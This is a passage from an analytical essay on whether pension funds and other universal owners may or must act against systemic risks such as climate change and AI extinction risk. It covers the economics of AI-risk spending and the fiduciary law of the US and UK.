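Tallarita acknowledges there is little evidence on how markets discount the benefits of preventing climate change, and 7 percent may be too high. An investment that pays off mainly when the rest of the economy does badly works like insurance, and investors accept a lower return on insurance. A pension fund with obligations decades ahead may also be more patient than the average shareholder. But even at 5 percent, the fund would pay only about $20 million to avert the damage in 2150.

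The discount rate matters much less for nearer dangers. Raising it from 2 to 7 percent lowers the present value of damage in 2033 by 38 percent, and that of damage in 2150 by more than 99 percent. If advanced AI caused a catastrophe within ten or twenty years, the discount rate would not be the main reason a portfolio owner undervalued it.

### The most a portfolio can lose

A bigger reason is that a portfolio can't lose more than it is worth, whereas people can lose their lives. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of any actual risk.

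Suppose a measure would cut the probability of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and a fund holds $2 trillion. Extinction would wipe out the whole fund, so the measure saves it an expected loss of

0.001 × $2 trillion = $2 billion.

In expected money, the measure can't be worth more than that to the fund. Now value each of the world's 8 billion lives at $1 million, a tenth of the figure that US agencies use in safety policy. The measure is then worth

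0.001 × 8 billion × $1 million = $8 trillion,

or 4,000 times as much. The two answers would agree only if a life were worth $250.

The gap remains even when all the world's shareholders are counted. Judging by the stakes Norway's fund holds, the world's listed companies are together worth about 48 times as much as the fund. If the same ratio held for the $2 trillion fund, the world's shareholders would have $96 trillion to lose. The measure would be worth at most $96 billion to all of them together, or $12,000 a life.

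For a pension fund, even the $2 billion loss would not show up as a shortfall of assets against liabilities. Extinction would destroy the fund's assets, but it would also end its obligations, because nobody would be left to draw a pension.

### Whether survival is among the beneficiaries' interests

The people a fiduciary acts for have more to lose than their savings. Suppose the $2 trillion belongs to 10 million members, each with $200,000. The cut in extinction risk preserves an expected $200 of each member's savings. If a life is valued at $10 million, the same cut is worth $10,000 to each member. Even a trustee who cared about nobody outside the fund would value the cut at $100 billion if members' lives counted, but at $2 billion if only their money did.

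Members surely have an interest in staying alive, but it is harder to say whether a trustee is there to serve that interest. One argument for counting it is that a pension is worth nothing to a dead member, so survival is a condition of the benefit the trustee has to provide. This argument justifies counting only the $200, because it values survival for the sake of the pension. To get to $10,000, the trustee has to value the member's life for its own sake.

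The argument against this is that members also have interests in good hospitals and safe roads, and nobody expects a pension fund to provide those. Members gave the trustee their savings for a limited purpose. If the trustee may spend those savings on anything that benefits members as people, the duty of loyalty no longer limits the trustee much. One could reply that extinction is a special case because it defeats every purpose, including paying pensions. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the members' money the trustee may spend to prevent extinction.

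A trustee who weighs survival as well as returns goes beyond the strict theory of universal ownership, in which the motive is financial. Tallarita explicitly leaves shareholders' non-financial preferences out of the analysis, so the study can't rule out that beneficiaries would want a fund to do more than its returns justify.

### What a society would pay

Governments regularly put a price on small changes in the risk of death. If each of a million people would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

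In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million to estimate how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. If spending could remove the whole risk, this would be about 5 percent of GDP a year for twenty years. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison is only suggestive because, as Jones notes, it is unclear whether 4 percent was the right amount.

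The study's formal model allows for spending that only partly works. A representative person has an income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The person chooses x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV.

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction at the end of the period, V is the value of life after that, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less equals the value of the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys.

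In the baseline, the risk without any spending is 1 percent, and it arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. Each further dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
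| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including risks anywhere from zero to 2 percent. Spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. Spending was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

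These percentages look too high by the study's own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American, and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The cause seems to be that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but income in ten-year blocks. With both in years, the best choice under the baseline assumptions is to spend nothing, and the averages from the random runs must be too high as well.

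The case for heavy spending then depends on a larger risk or on better ways to use the money. Many AI researchers think the risk is larger. In a survey that Jones cites, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a 5 percent risk and the units corrected, optimal spending in the model is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a smaller amount, $100 billion a year (a third of 1 percent of American GDP), and this figure passes the check. Over ten years it would cost each American about $3,000, which would be worth paying if it lowered their risk of death by 0.03 percentage points. Based on the earlier illustration, the same cut in extinction risk would save the world's shareholders less than $30 billion in expected losses, while the programme would cost $1 trillion. The spending could therefore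 be worthwhile for the country but make no sense as an investment.

Other economists also favour spending large sums. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a planner who acts for society as a whole. Even if the probability of doom is only 1 percent, a figure they associate with Yann LeCun and place at the bottom of the range among AI experts, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending to guard against catastrophes, even without special weight on the distant future.

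### What the discussants questioned

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, one of two economists' formal responses to Jones's study, accepts its main conclusion but doubts that the value of a statistical life predicts what countries will pay to prevent extinction. She tests this with asteroids, which could also destroy a city or a civilization. She estimates that ten years of American planetary defence, at a generous $3 billion, lowered the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected deaths prevented, so the country paid about $0.75 million for each, about a tenth of the comparable $7.5 million benchmark in Jones's study.

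Chevalier leaves open whether people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths or are poor at judging tiny probabilities. Low spending is weak evidence of what protection is worth, since governments underspend on many things that voters value, but it is better evidence of what governments will do.

Chevalier's other objection is that the benefits cross borders. A country that vaccinates its own citizens first keeps much of the benefit, but a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, so other countries can leave it to pay. If one country slows its AI development, others may speed theirs up. She also points out that the study doesn't specify who would spend the money. A universal owner would have a worse free-rider problem than a large state, though its cross-border holdings might make it seem a natural candidate. The United States has about 4 percent of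 the world's lives at stake, whereas Norway's fund owns 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and doesn't count lives in its accounts.

The other discussant, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warns in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025) that the way a survey frames its questions can bias estimates of AI risk. He quotes critics who think the survey used as an input here leaned toward existential danger. He also asks whether spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals to reduce the risk would also affect development. If the two can't be separated, much of the cost of safety would be lost growth, which wouldn't appear in any safety budget.

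### The same portfolio gains from AI

That cost matters a great deal to an owner of the whole market, which stands to profit if AI makes the economy grow faster. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society should continue for as long as

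growth rate > annual risk × v,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States today v is about 6, so the right-hand side is 6 percent and it makes sense to continue. As people get richer, they value another year of life more and another purchase less. When v reaches 10, they should stop.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less satisfying. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, society continues for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a more cautious but equally standard assumption, it stops after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer and accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, it should never start, because 2 × 6 is more than 10.

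A fund that maximized expected value would never have a reason to stop. It would value an extra dollar the same however many it already had, so v would stay at 1 and growth of 10 percent would always outweigh a risk of 1 percent. After 40 years the expected value of its portfolio would be 55 × 0.67, or about 37 times what it started with, and another year would raise it further. Real trustees are more cautious, but usually about how much money the fund might lose.

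The $2 trillion fund from the earlier illustration faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose a faster race to advanced AI would add 1 percent to the fund's value and 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The fund would gain $20 billion against an expected loss of about $2 billion, while the expected loss of human life, valued at $1 million per person, would be $8 trillion. With a gain of 10 percent, the fund would break even at an extinction risk of about 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the result doesn't depend much on them, and a portfolio with more of its money in AI companies would gain more from speed.

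Delaying AI is an alternative to building it now or never building it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds to Jones's model a pause for safety work and growth without advanced AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. The same is true for a fund. At a 7 percent discount rate, waiting a year for a 10 percent gain costs the $2 trillion fund about $13 billion. An owner who thought a pause would cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points would therefore have a financial reason to want one.

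Counting the members' lives doesn't always favour caution either. Jones calculates that if AI also cured diseases and halved death rates, even quite risk-averse people would accept an extinction risk of around 25 percent, because they would be trading one risk of death for another. Older members of a pension scheme might have more reason to accept that risk than their grandchildren.

Some disasters could leave the portfolio better off. Lashkari's list of possible AI catastrophes includes mass unemployment and the concentration of economic and political power, neither of which necessarily lowers share prices. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), whose main text was written by AI agents to Chen's specification, models such a case. In its numerical example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so that household consumes 25 percent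 less. An owner of the whole market would record a large gain, because dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their former level and those from other companies rise by a fifth.

AI shares therefore offer investors some insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI, which is an exception to the third premise. The insurance is incomplete, because founders and early backers hold much of the ownership privately. It is also worthless in an extinction, so in Chen's model a higher chance of extinction narrows the price gap between AI shares and others. Only people with savings to invest get the insurance. A worker who loses a job to AI and owns no shares gets nothing from the rise in dividends, while a retired member of a large pension fund may be better off overall.

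## Whether fiduciary law permits or requires action on systemic risk

The fifth premise is that the law obliges pension trustees to campaign against an economy-wide harm if they conclude that doing so would leave their members richer. Its defenders often conflate three claims: that trustees may consider systemic risk, that they must consider it, and that they must try to reduce it.

A pension scheme can take a systemic risk into account without reducing it. If it fears a banking crash, it could hold fewer shares, assume lower returns or ask the employer for higher contributions. These steps protect the members but do not make a crash less likely. Much of the legal authority that advocates cite for a duty to reduce systemic risk is about protecting the fund in this way.

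### The case for a duty

Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that almost every American state has adopted, courts now ask whether a trustee's decision made sense for the portfolio as a whole, rather than judging each investment separately. A vote that lowers Exxon's share price isn't imprudent for that reason alone if the trustee has good grounds to expect a larger gain elsewhere in the portfolio.

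Gordon goes further, arguing that pension managers fall short of their duty if they ignore systematic risk in their dealings with companies. Private-sector pension plans in the United States come under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which requires fiduciaries to act solely in the interest of members and for the exclusive purpose of providing their benefits. Gordon argues that reducing systematic risk serves that purpose by improving risk-adjusted returns. The argument doesn't rely on any social goal, so it fits even the strict rule that the US Labor Department had adopted three months earlier.

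But a trustee can fall short of the ideal without breaking the law. In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), the US Supreme Court told judges to allow for the range of reasonable judgments a fiduciary may make. Gordon therefore makes a strong case that trustees may act on systematic risk and a good case that they should at least consider it. The law would require them to act only where no reasonable trustee would decline, which will be rare because leakage and discount rates are so uncertain. The most likely case is a vote that costs almost nothing, such as backing a big bank's cautious managers against an activist.

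The law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer made the fullest legal case for acting on systemic risk in *A Legal Framework for Impact* (2021), which covers eleven jurisdictions. The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, the PRI and the Generation Foundation commissioned it. Freshfields separates investors who pursue a social or environmental goal for its own sake from those who pursue it as a means to their financial returns. Universal owners are in the second group. Freshfields finds that if such an investor concludes, or ought to conclude, that a problem like climate change is a material risk to its financial objectives, it will generally have to consider what, if anything, it can do to reduce the risk, and act accordingly.

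This goes beyond the firm's 2005 report for the same UN initiative, which found that investors were clearly allowed, and arguably required, to use environmental and social factors to predict financial performance. Yet a trustee who considers the options and reasonably finds none worth the money still meets the newer standard. The duty to act therefore depends on the fourth premise, that the fund can reduce the harm at a profit. The newer standard is a law firm's opinion, written for clients who promote this kind of investing, and no court has to follow it. Still, it seems right that the duty is conditional.

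Other advocates attach fewer conditions. Rissman, in *When Fiduciaries Collide*, imagines a trustee who decides that low wages and carbon pollution threaten members' savings. The trustee's stake in any one company is so small that a loss there would be negligible, so prudence calls for pressing the company to change and, if it refuses, campaigning against its directors. The comparison is lopsided, because restraint at one company averts only that company's share of the damage, which may also be negligible. Rissman also concedes that campaigns against directors may not work and that lobbying governments costs money with no guarantee of success. A trustee who shared those doubts could hardly be in breach of duty for declining to try.

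### Fairness between older and younger members

Trustees also owe a duty of impartiality, which requires them to consider the interests of all their members fairly, including those who will draw pensions decades from now. The US Supreme Court applied this duty to ERISA plans in *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996). James Hawley, Keith Johnson and Edward Waitzer argued in *Reclaiming Fiduciary Duty Balance* (2011) that pension funds had neglected it, and that a preoccupation with short-term results shifts risks onto the young.

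Suppose a pension scheme could spend £10 million now on a campaign that would save it £100 million in 40 years, and its investments otherwise earn 5 percent a year. The saving is worth £14.2 million today, which is more than the campaign costs. Trustees who look only ten years ahead will see a cost and no benefit, but younger members can fairly complain if the trustees reject the campaign.

If the campaign would save only £40 million, however, young members are better off without it, because £10 million left in the fund would grow to £70 million. The duty of impartiality requires trustees to look far enough ahead, but it can't justify a campaign that earns less than the scheme's other investments.

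Impartiality can even count against a campaign when each member of a plan has a separate account, because a 64-year-old who bears part of the cost may have spent most of the money before the benefit arrives. English courts also give trustees wide discretion. In *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that trustees may prefer some members to others, provided they use their powers for the proper purpose and consider what is relevant. Impartiality is therefore a good reason to require trustees to consider distant dangers, but it gives little support for requiring any particular response.

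### The sole-interest rule

The main legal objection concerns motive. Under the sole-interest rule, part of the duty of loyalty, a trustee who acts partly to help someone else breaches that duty even if the beneficiaries gain. The rule is strict because it is hard for beneficiaries to monitor trustees and for judges to disentangle mixed motives. Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026) quotes one defender of the strict approach who warns of a slippery slope and would bar trustees from considering anything except providing retirement benefits.

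The law professors Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff applied the rule to environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing in *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (2020). They argue that a trustee may use ESG factors only if the trustee reasonably concludes that doing so will improve the beneficiaries' return for the risk they bear, and does it for that reason alone. A trustee may not invest to benefit third parties unless the terms of the trust or the beneficiaries authorize it, and ERISA doesn't let a pension plan authorize it.

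Universal owners can meet both conditions in principle, since their stated aim is a more valuable portfolio. Proving that they meet them is difficult, because many trustees who worry about climate change's effect on the fund also worry about its effect on everyone else, and a court that reads their emails will find both concerns.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff deny that the law requires trustees to invest on ESG factors, partly because share prices may already reflect those factors, in which case a trustee can't profit by trading on them. This is a good argument against someone who claims to pick better shares, but not against a universal owner. If prices already include the expected damage from climate change, reducing that damage should raise them.

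For private American plans, the rule also means that a trustee may count members' savings but not their survival. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the benefits ERISA protects are financial. In the earlier illustration, a small cut in extinction risk was worth $200 to each member as a saver and $10,000 as a person who wants to live, and an ERISA trustee may count only the $200.

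### One fund pays and every fund gains

A trustee owes a duty to the fund's own members, but a healthier economy helps the members of every fund. Suppose ten funds each own 1 percent of the market, and a campaign costing $20 million would raise the market's value by $1 billion. The table gives the result for one fund, in millions of dollars.

| What the fund does | Gain | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
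| Runs the campaign alone | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Shares the cost with the other nine | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Stays out while the other nine pay | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stays out, and the campaign fails to start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The duty of loyalty can't require the trustees to run the campaign alone, because their members would lose $10 million. It may even forbid them to join if the other nine will go ahead regardless, since joining would then cost the members $2 million and gain them nothing. Trustees who stayed out for this reason would be free-riding out of loyalty to their members rather than selfishness.

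One answer is a conditional pledge, in which each fund promises to pay only if all ten promise. A fund that stays out then gets nothing instead of $8 million, so the duty of loyalty favours joining. Funds that coordinate this way have to consider competition law. A fund that owned 3 percent of the market would gain $30 million, so it could pay the whole $20 million itself without partners.

A legislature could also impose the same duty on every fund at once, just as it can tax everyone to pay for a lighthouse. This is the best reply to the objection, but it is an argument for changing the law. Under the existing duty, each fund's trustees must consider what their own contribution would add.

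### What trustees and members can prove

Courts review how trustees reached a decision rather than its outcome, so trustees don't have to prove that a campaign will work. Suppose three things must go right: the company agrees to the fund's demands, competitors don't fill the gap, and the fund's other holdings gain more than the company loses. If each is 70 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all three happen is 34 percent. A campaign that cost £1 million and would bring in £10 million if it succeeded would be well worth running at those odds.

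A member who sues the trustees for not running the campaign has a much harder task, because to recover money the member has to show that the failure caused a loss. A 34 percent chance is below the more-likely-than-not standard of civil courts, at least if the judge takes the three steps together. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), the English Court of Appeal found that a bank had misunderstood its powers over a family trust and failed to review the investments regularly. The beneficiary still lost, because she couldn't prove that proper management would have left her better off. A claim over a campaign that never took place would be even harder to prove.

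More modest aims would make an effect easier to show. Gosling doubts that limiting warming to 1.5°C is the best goal for a portfolio, or that investors could achieve it even if it were. Gosling recommends realistic requests to companies, support for sound public policy, small investments that credibly reduce climate risk, and better treatment of that risk in investment models. Trustees who keep to these measures are less likely to act in conflict with their duties, but they will also reduce climate risk by less.

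### The American rules

The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, has rewritten its rule on investment duties under each recent president.

| Version | What a fiduciary may consider | When two investments are financially equal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | Financial factors only | Other factors, with written reasons | Replaced |
| 2022 rule | Factors relevant to risk and return, which can include the economic effects of climate change | Other benefits may decide | In force, but the department no longer defends it |
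| 2026 proposal | Members' financial interests only, with no reference to ESG | No tiebreaker | Open to public comment |

The first Trump administration's rule required fiduciaries to choose investments solely on "pecuniary factors", according to the Department of Labor's *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on Selecting Private-Sector Pension Plan Investments* (2026) says the Biden administration replaced the rule because the department thought it was discouraging the proper use of ESG factors.

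In its 2021 draft of the replacement, the department wrote that prudence may often require evaluating the economic effects of climate change. Commenters objected that this came close to a mandate, and the department removed it. Even the American rule most favourable to universal owners therefore expressly permitted fiduciaries to weigh climate risk, but any obligation to do so had to come from the general principle that a prudent fiduciary considers what is relevant.

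Congress voted to rescind the 2022 rule, President Biden vetoed the resolution, and a coalition of states sued. Latham & Watkins' *US Government Reopens Discussion of Private Pension Investments Expectations* reports that a federal court in Texas upheld the rule and the states appealed. In May 2025 the Department of Labor, by then under President Trump, told the appeals court that it would stop defending the rule and write a new one.

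The Labor Department released its proposal on 23 November 2026, with 60 days for comment. *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026) reports that fiduciaries would have to act only to provide members' retirement income and financial benefits, whether they are choosing investments, voting or talking with companies. An official said an ESG fund would "very rarely" suit a retirement plan. The asset managers' trade body welcomed the proposal, while the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow expressed "deep concern" in *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers' Retirement Security* (2026).

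Those terms don't forbid a trustee to vote for a lower risk of financial crisis, because the purpose of such a vote is to benefit members financially. But the vote would likely be received differently. The department complains that investors have used votes to press ESG goals on companies, so a trustee who voted against one company's profits for the sake of the portfolio would need a written financial case. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to curb ESG investing by ERISA plans. If it became law, a later administration could not undo it by changing a rule.

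State law, not ERISA, governs the pension funds of state and local governments, including the New York fund and CalPERS. Rissman describes a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for the states. The bill's definition of a "material" risk would exclude any part that relates mainly to events that are "systemic, general, or not investment-specific in nature". ERISA plans are permitted to weigh systemic risk, but public funds in a state that adopted this wording could lose even that permission.

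### *Spence v. American Airlines*

In the leading American case, a pilot named Bryan Spence objected to how BlackRock was voting the shares in American Airlines' 401(k) plans. A 401(k) is a workplace plan in which each member has an individual account. The plans held about $26 billion at the end of 2021, and BlackRock managed about $11 billion of that, much of it in index funds. In 2021 BlackRock had helped elect three directors at Exxon against management's wishes. Spence claimed that the airline had let BlackRock use members' savings to pursue social goals.

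In *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc.* (2025), Judge Reed O'Connor of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas held that the airline and its benefits committee had breached the duty of loyalty but not the duty of prudence.

Courts judge a fiduciary's prudence under ERISA by comparing its conduct with that of similar fiduciaries. Spence could not name one ERISA fiduciary that had dismissed BlackRock over the Exxon vote or taken voting rights back from it, and American's procedures were at least as careful as its peers'. Judge O'Connor called the result shocking but thought the law required it.

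The airline did badly on loyalty, which depends on motive. BlackRock owned about 5 percent of American's shares and held about $400 million of its debt. The manager who handled that relationship also oversaw BlackRock's work for the plans, and executives with corporate climate goals approved of what BlackRock was doing. O'Connor found that these interests had kept the committee from questioning BlackRock's votes.

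The split makes it safer for trustees to ignore systemic risk than to act on it. If most funds ignore the risk, a trustee who ignores it too is probably prudent. But a trustee who acts can't defend against a charge of disloyalty by showing that other funds act the same way. By this reasoning, prudence could require trustees to reduce systemic risk only after many funds had started doing so voluntarily.

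O'Connor accepted that fiduciaries may consider ESG risks "through a strictly financial lens", but applied it too narrowly for universal owners. O'Connor wrote that it made no "rational economic sense" for a shareholder to encourage Exxon to undermine its own profits, any more than to press Microsoft to sell less software. That is true for someone who owns only Exxon. But the airline's employees held funds that tracked the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, so what matters for them is whether Exxon's loss would be smaller than the gain to hundreds of other companies, which O'Connor doesn't address in this passage.

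In another of O'Connor's examples, an investment manager who marks down 7-Eleven because its sugary drinks may cause diabetes does not have a financial reason just by calling it one. A universal owner might reply that diabetes raises health costs and lowers productivity across the portfolio. O'Connor's standard would require an objective and rigorous analysis to support that claim, which is fair. BlackRock never had to meet that standard at American because nobody there asked it to justify its votes financially.

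The opinion is less clear about mixed motives. In one hypothetical, a manager opposes an increase in oil production because of climate change and also expects some financial benefit. O'Connor classes this as ESG investing because the financial motive isn't the only one. Yet when he sets out the law of loyalty, he asks whether other interests *primarily* motivated the fiduciary. A trustee with a sound portfolio-wide calculation and a private concern for the climate might pass that test but fail the stricter one applied in the hypothetical.

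In a final judgment on 30 September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas awarded no damages, because Spence had not shown that the plans lost money. It permanently barred the airline from allowing votes or other stewardship for non-financial ends. It also required that two independent members join the committee and that the plans' managers certify each year that they pursued only objectives based on "provable financial performance". Few campaigns against systemic risk could meet that standard. But the judgment also requires managers to vote in the interest of long-term returns on members' investments, which include the whole index fund.

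Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026) reports that in February 2026 O'Connor refused to reconsider his ruling, clarified how the airline could comply, and awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million. The airline could still appeal at that point. According to Willkie, no other court had ruled on the substance of how ERISA's duties apply to ESG investing. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and a fund without the airline's unusual conflicts of interest could argue that its case is different.

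### British trustees

An English court considered a forerunner of the universal-owner argument in *Cowan v Scargill* (1984). The mineworkers' union appointed half the trustees of a coal industry pension scheme with assets of about £3 billion. The union's trustees wanted the scheme to stop adding to its overseas investments and to avoid industries that competed with coal, partly because they argued that a stronger British economy would benefit members. Sir Robert Megarry ruled against them. He held that members' best interests normally meant their best financial interests, and he could not see how restrictions on even so large a fund's investments would materially affect the national economy. He did not rule out that members could benefit through the wider economy, but he found no evidence that they would in this case.

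*Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022) gave trustees more freedom. The High Court allowed, but did not require, two charities to exclude investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement, even though this ruled out a large part of the market. It held that charity trustees may avoid investments they reasonably believe conflict with the charity's purposes, after weighing the likely financial cost. Protecting the environment was one of these charities' main purposes, whereas a pension scheme exists to pay pensions. Pension trustees could therefore use this reasoning only by showing that an investment threatened the pensions, which is a financial question.

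For British pension schemes, regulations matter more than either case. Since 2019 most trustees have had to state their policy on financially material considerations, including climate change. Since 2021 the largest schemes have also had to assess climate risks, test their portfolios against different levels of warming and publish the results. The same rules have applied since 2022 to schemes with £1 billion or more in assets. Trustees of schemes this large must therefore consider one systemic risk, but they can fully meet that duty without trying to slow climate change.

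The Financial Markets Law Committee, a body of senior lawyers that studies legal uncertainty in finance, addressed the general duty in *Pension Fund Trustees and Fiduciary Duties* (2024). It concluded that climate change can be a financial factor. Trustees must take account of the financial factors relevant to their decision and shouldn't ignore one because it is hard to quantify, but they decide how much weight to give each factor. The paper has no legal force, but it is a reliable guide to existing law, and its reasoning would also apply to other systemic risks that threaten returns. Rissman adds that the Pensions Regulator regards managing systemic risk as central to a trustee's role.

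Many trustees remained unsure, and Baroness Hayman told the House of Lords that confusion about long-term systemic risks was making them too cautious (Parallel Parliament, *All 4 Baroness Hayman contributions to the Pension Schemes Bill 2024-26*). In March 2026 the government proposed a clause that would have required ministers to issue guidance on trustees' investment duties. According to the consultancy LCP, the guidance could have explained what counts as a financially material consideration and what members' best interests are, and trustees would have had to take it into account.

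A separate amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Pension Schemes Bill* (2026), called for guidance on how trustees "may" take account of climate change, social factors and members' standards of living. The last item was the most radical, because a member's standard of living depends on much more than a pension. The word "may", however, would permit trustees to consider these factors without requiring them to.

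The Lords rejected the government's clause, and the Pension Schemes Act became law without it. Linklaters' *Pension Schemes Act 2026* notes that guidance under the clause would have covered system-level considerations and that the government is reviewing what to do next. The guidance was meant to help trustees comply with duties they already have, so the defeat leaves those duties unchanged. Trustees may consider systemic risk on financial grounds and must do so where it is financially material, but no statute or judgment requires them to reduce it.

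### Liability for doing nothing

As of December 2026, no court appears to have held a trustee liable for failing to reduce a systemic risk. The closest to a successful claim came in Australia, where Mark McVeigh, a member of the Retail Employees Superannuation Trust, sued the fund over its handling of climate risk. The fund settled in 2020, acknowledged that climate change was a material and current financial risk, and adopted a goal of net-zero emissions for its portfolio by 2050. The settlement set no precedent, but it shows that a fund may prefer changing its policy to defending it in court.

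British claimants were less successful. Two members of the Universities Superannuation Scheme tried to sue the directors of its trustee company, partly because the scheme kept its fossil fuel investments without a credible plan to sell them. In *McGaughey v Universities Superannuation Scheme* (2023), the Court of Appeal refused to let the case proceed. The members were suing on the trustee company's behalf and had not shown that the company itself had suffered a loss.

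Rissman points to pending suits against the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board and the 401(k) plan of the property firm Cushman & Wakefield over alleged neglect of systemic risk. But a ruling that a fund must protect its members from climate damage would not establish a duty to prevent that damage.

Members of traditional American pension plans may be unable to sue in federal court when managers neglect a systemic risk, at least until that risk puts their own payments in serious danger. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), retirees accused their plan's managers of losing about $750 million. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue there because the plan owed them fixed monthly payments and had made all of them.

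## Duties and laws that pull the other way

When a trustee decides to act against a systemic risk, directors still run the companies that create it. Company law requires each director to serve the value of their own company, not the value of its shareholders' other investments.

Kahan and Rock find this rule in American cases from the nineteenth century onward. In *East Rome Town Co. v. Nagle* (1877), the majority shareholder of a Georgia company with a toll bridge wanted to end the toll because it would benefit in other ways. The court refused because the bridge had to earn money for all the shareholders. A universal owner that asks an oil company to leave profitable oil in the ground makes a similar request. It would lose income from that company but gain more elsewhere, while a shareholder who owns only the oil company would just lose income.

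The rule applies even when most shareholders would gain. During a takeover fight in 1985, the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon favoured a bidder who had promised to support the price of the company's notes, a form of debt. Revlon had issued those notes to its own shareholders a month earlier, so most noteholders were also shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court gave no weight to this overlap and held that directors who are selling a company for cash may not look after its noteholders. Directors may run a company for its owner's wider interests only if it has a single owner, because there are then no other shareholders to harm.

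Shareholders have much more freedom than directors. They can generally vote in their own interest, and a pension fund may support a resolution at Exxon purely because it would help the rest of the fund's portfolio. But most such resolutions are advisory, so the board has to decide whether carrying one out would be good for Exxon. The more openly supporters appeal to their other holdings, the harder it is for the board to agree.

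### What an open campaign would risk

Kahan and Rock imagine that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street sign an agreement to elect new boards at Exxon and Chevron that would commit to the 40 percent emissions cut in Condon's example. This would immediately create a problem under federal securities law, because a group that holds more than 10 percent of a company generally has to give up any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months, and index funds trade constantly as clients add and withdraw money.

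The greater danger would be that other shareholders could sue the directors for disloyalty after the two share prices fell by 20 percent. The campaign's own literature would help them prove the case. American companies can protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. If BlackRock's $31.5 billion stake were 6.7 percent of the two companies, which was its share of Exxon in 2021, a 20 percent fall would cost all their shareholders about $94 billion. By comparison, BlackRock's clients gained $3.4 billion in Condon's example.

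The managers could also be liable, either for helping the directors breach their duties or as a group that controlled the company. The claim that they controlled the company is now harder to make. Kahan and Rock thought a court might treat a group with 20 to 25 percent of the votes as a controller if it had also chosen the board, but since March 2025 a Delaware statute has generally required at least a third. The three managers had just under 20 percent of Exxon's votes in 2021. (Exxon was then a New Jersey company, but the analysis uses Delaware law, which governs most large American companies.) The claim that they helped the directors breach their duties would remain.

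Kahan and Rock admit that no manager would run such a campaign. They use it to show that each step that makes a campaign legally safer also makes it weaker. Directors have wide freedom to cut emissions if they can give a reason specific to their own company, such as falling demand for oil or stricter laws ahead. Investors who care about their whole portfolio therefore have to argue as if they cared only about Exxon.

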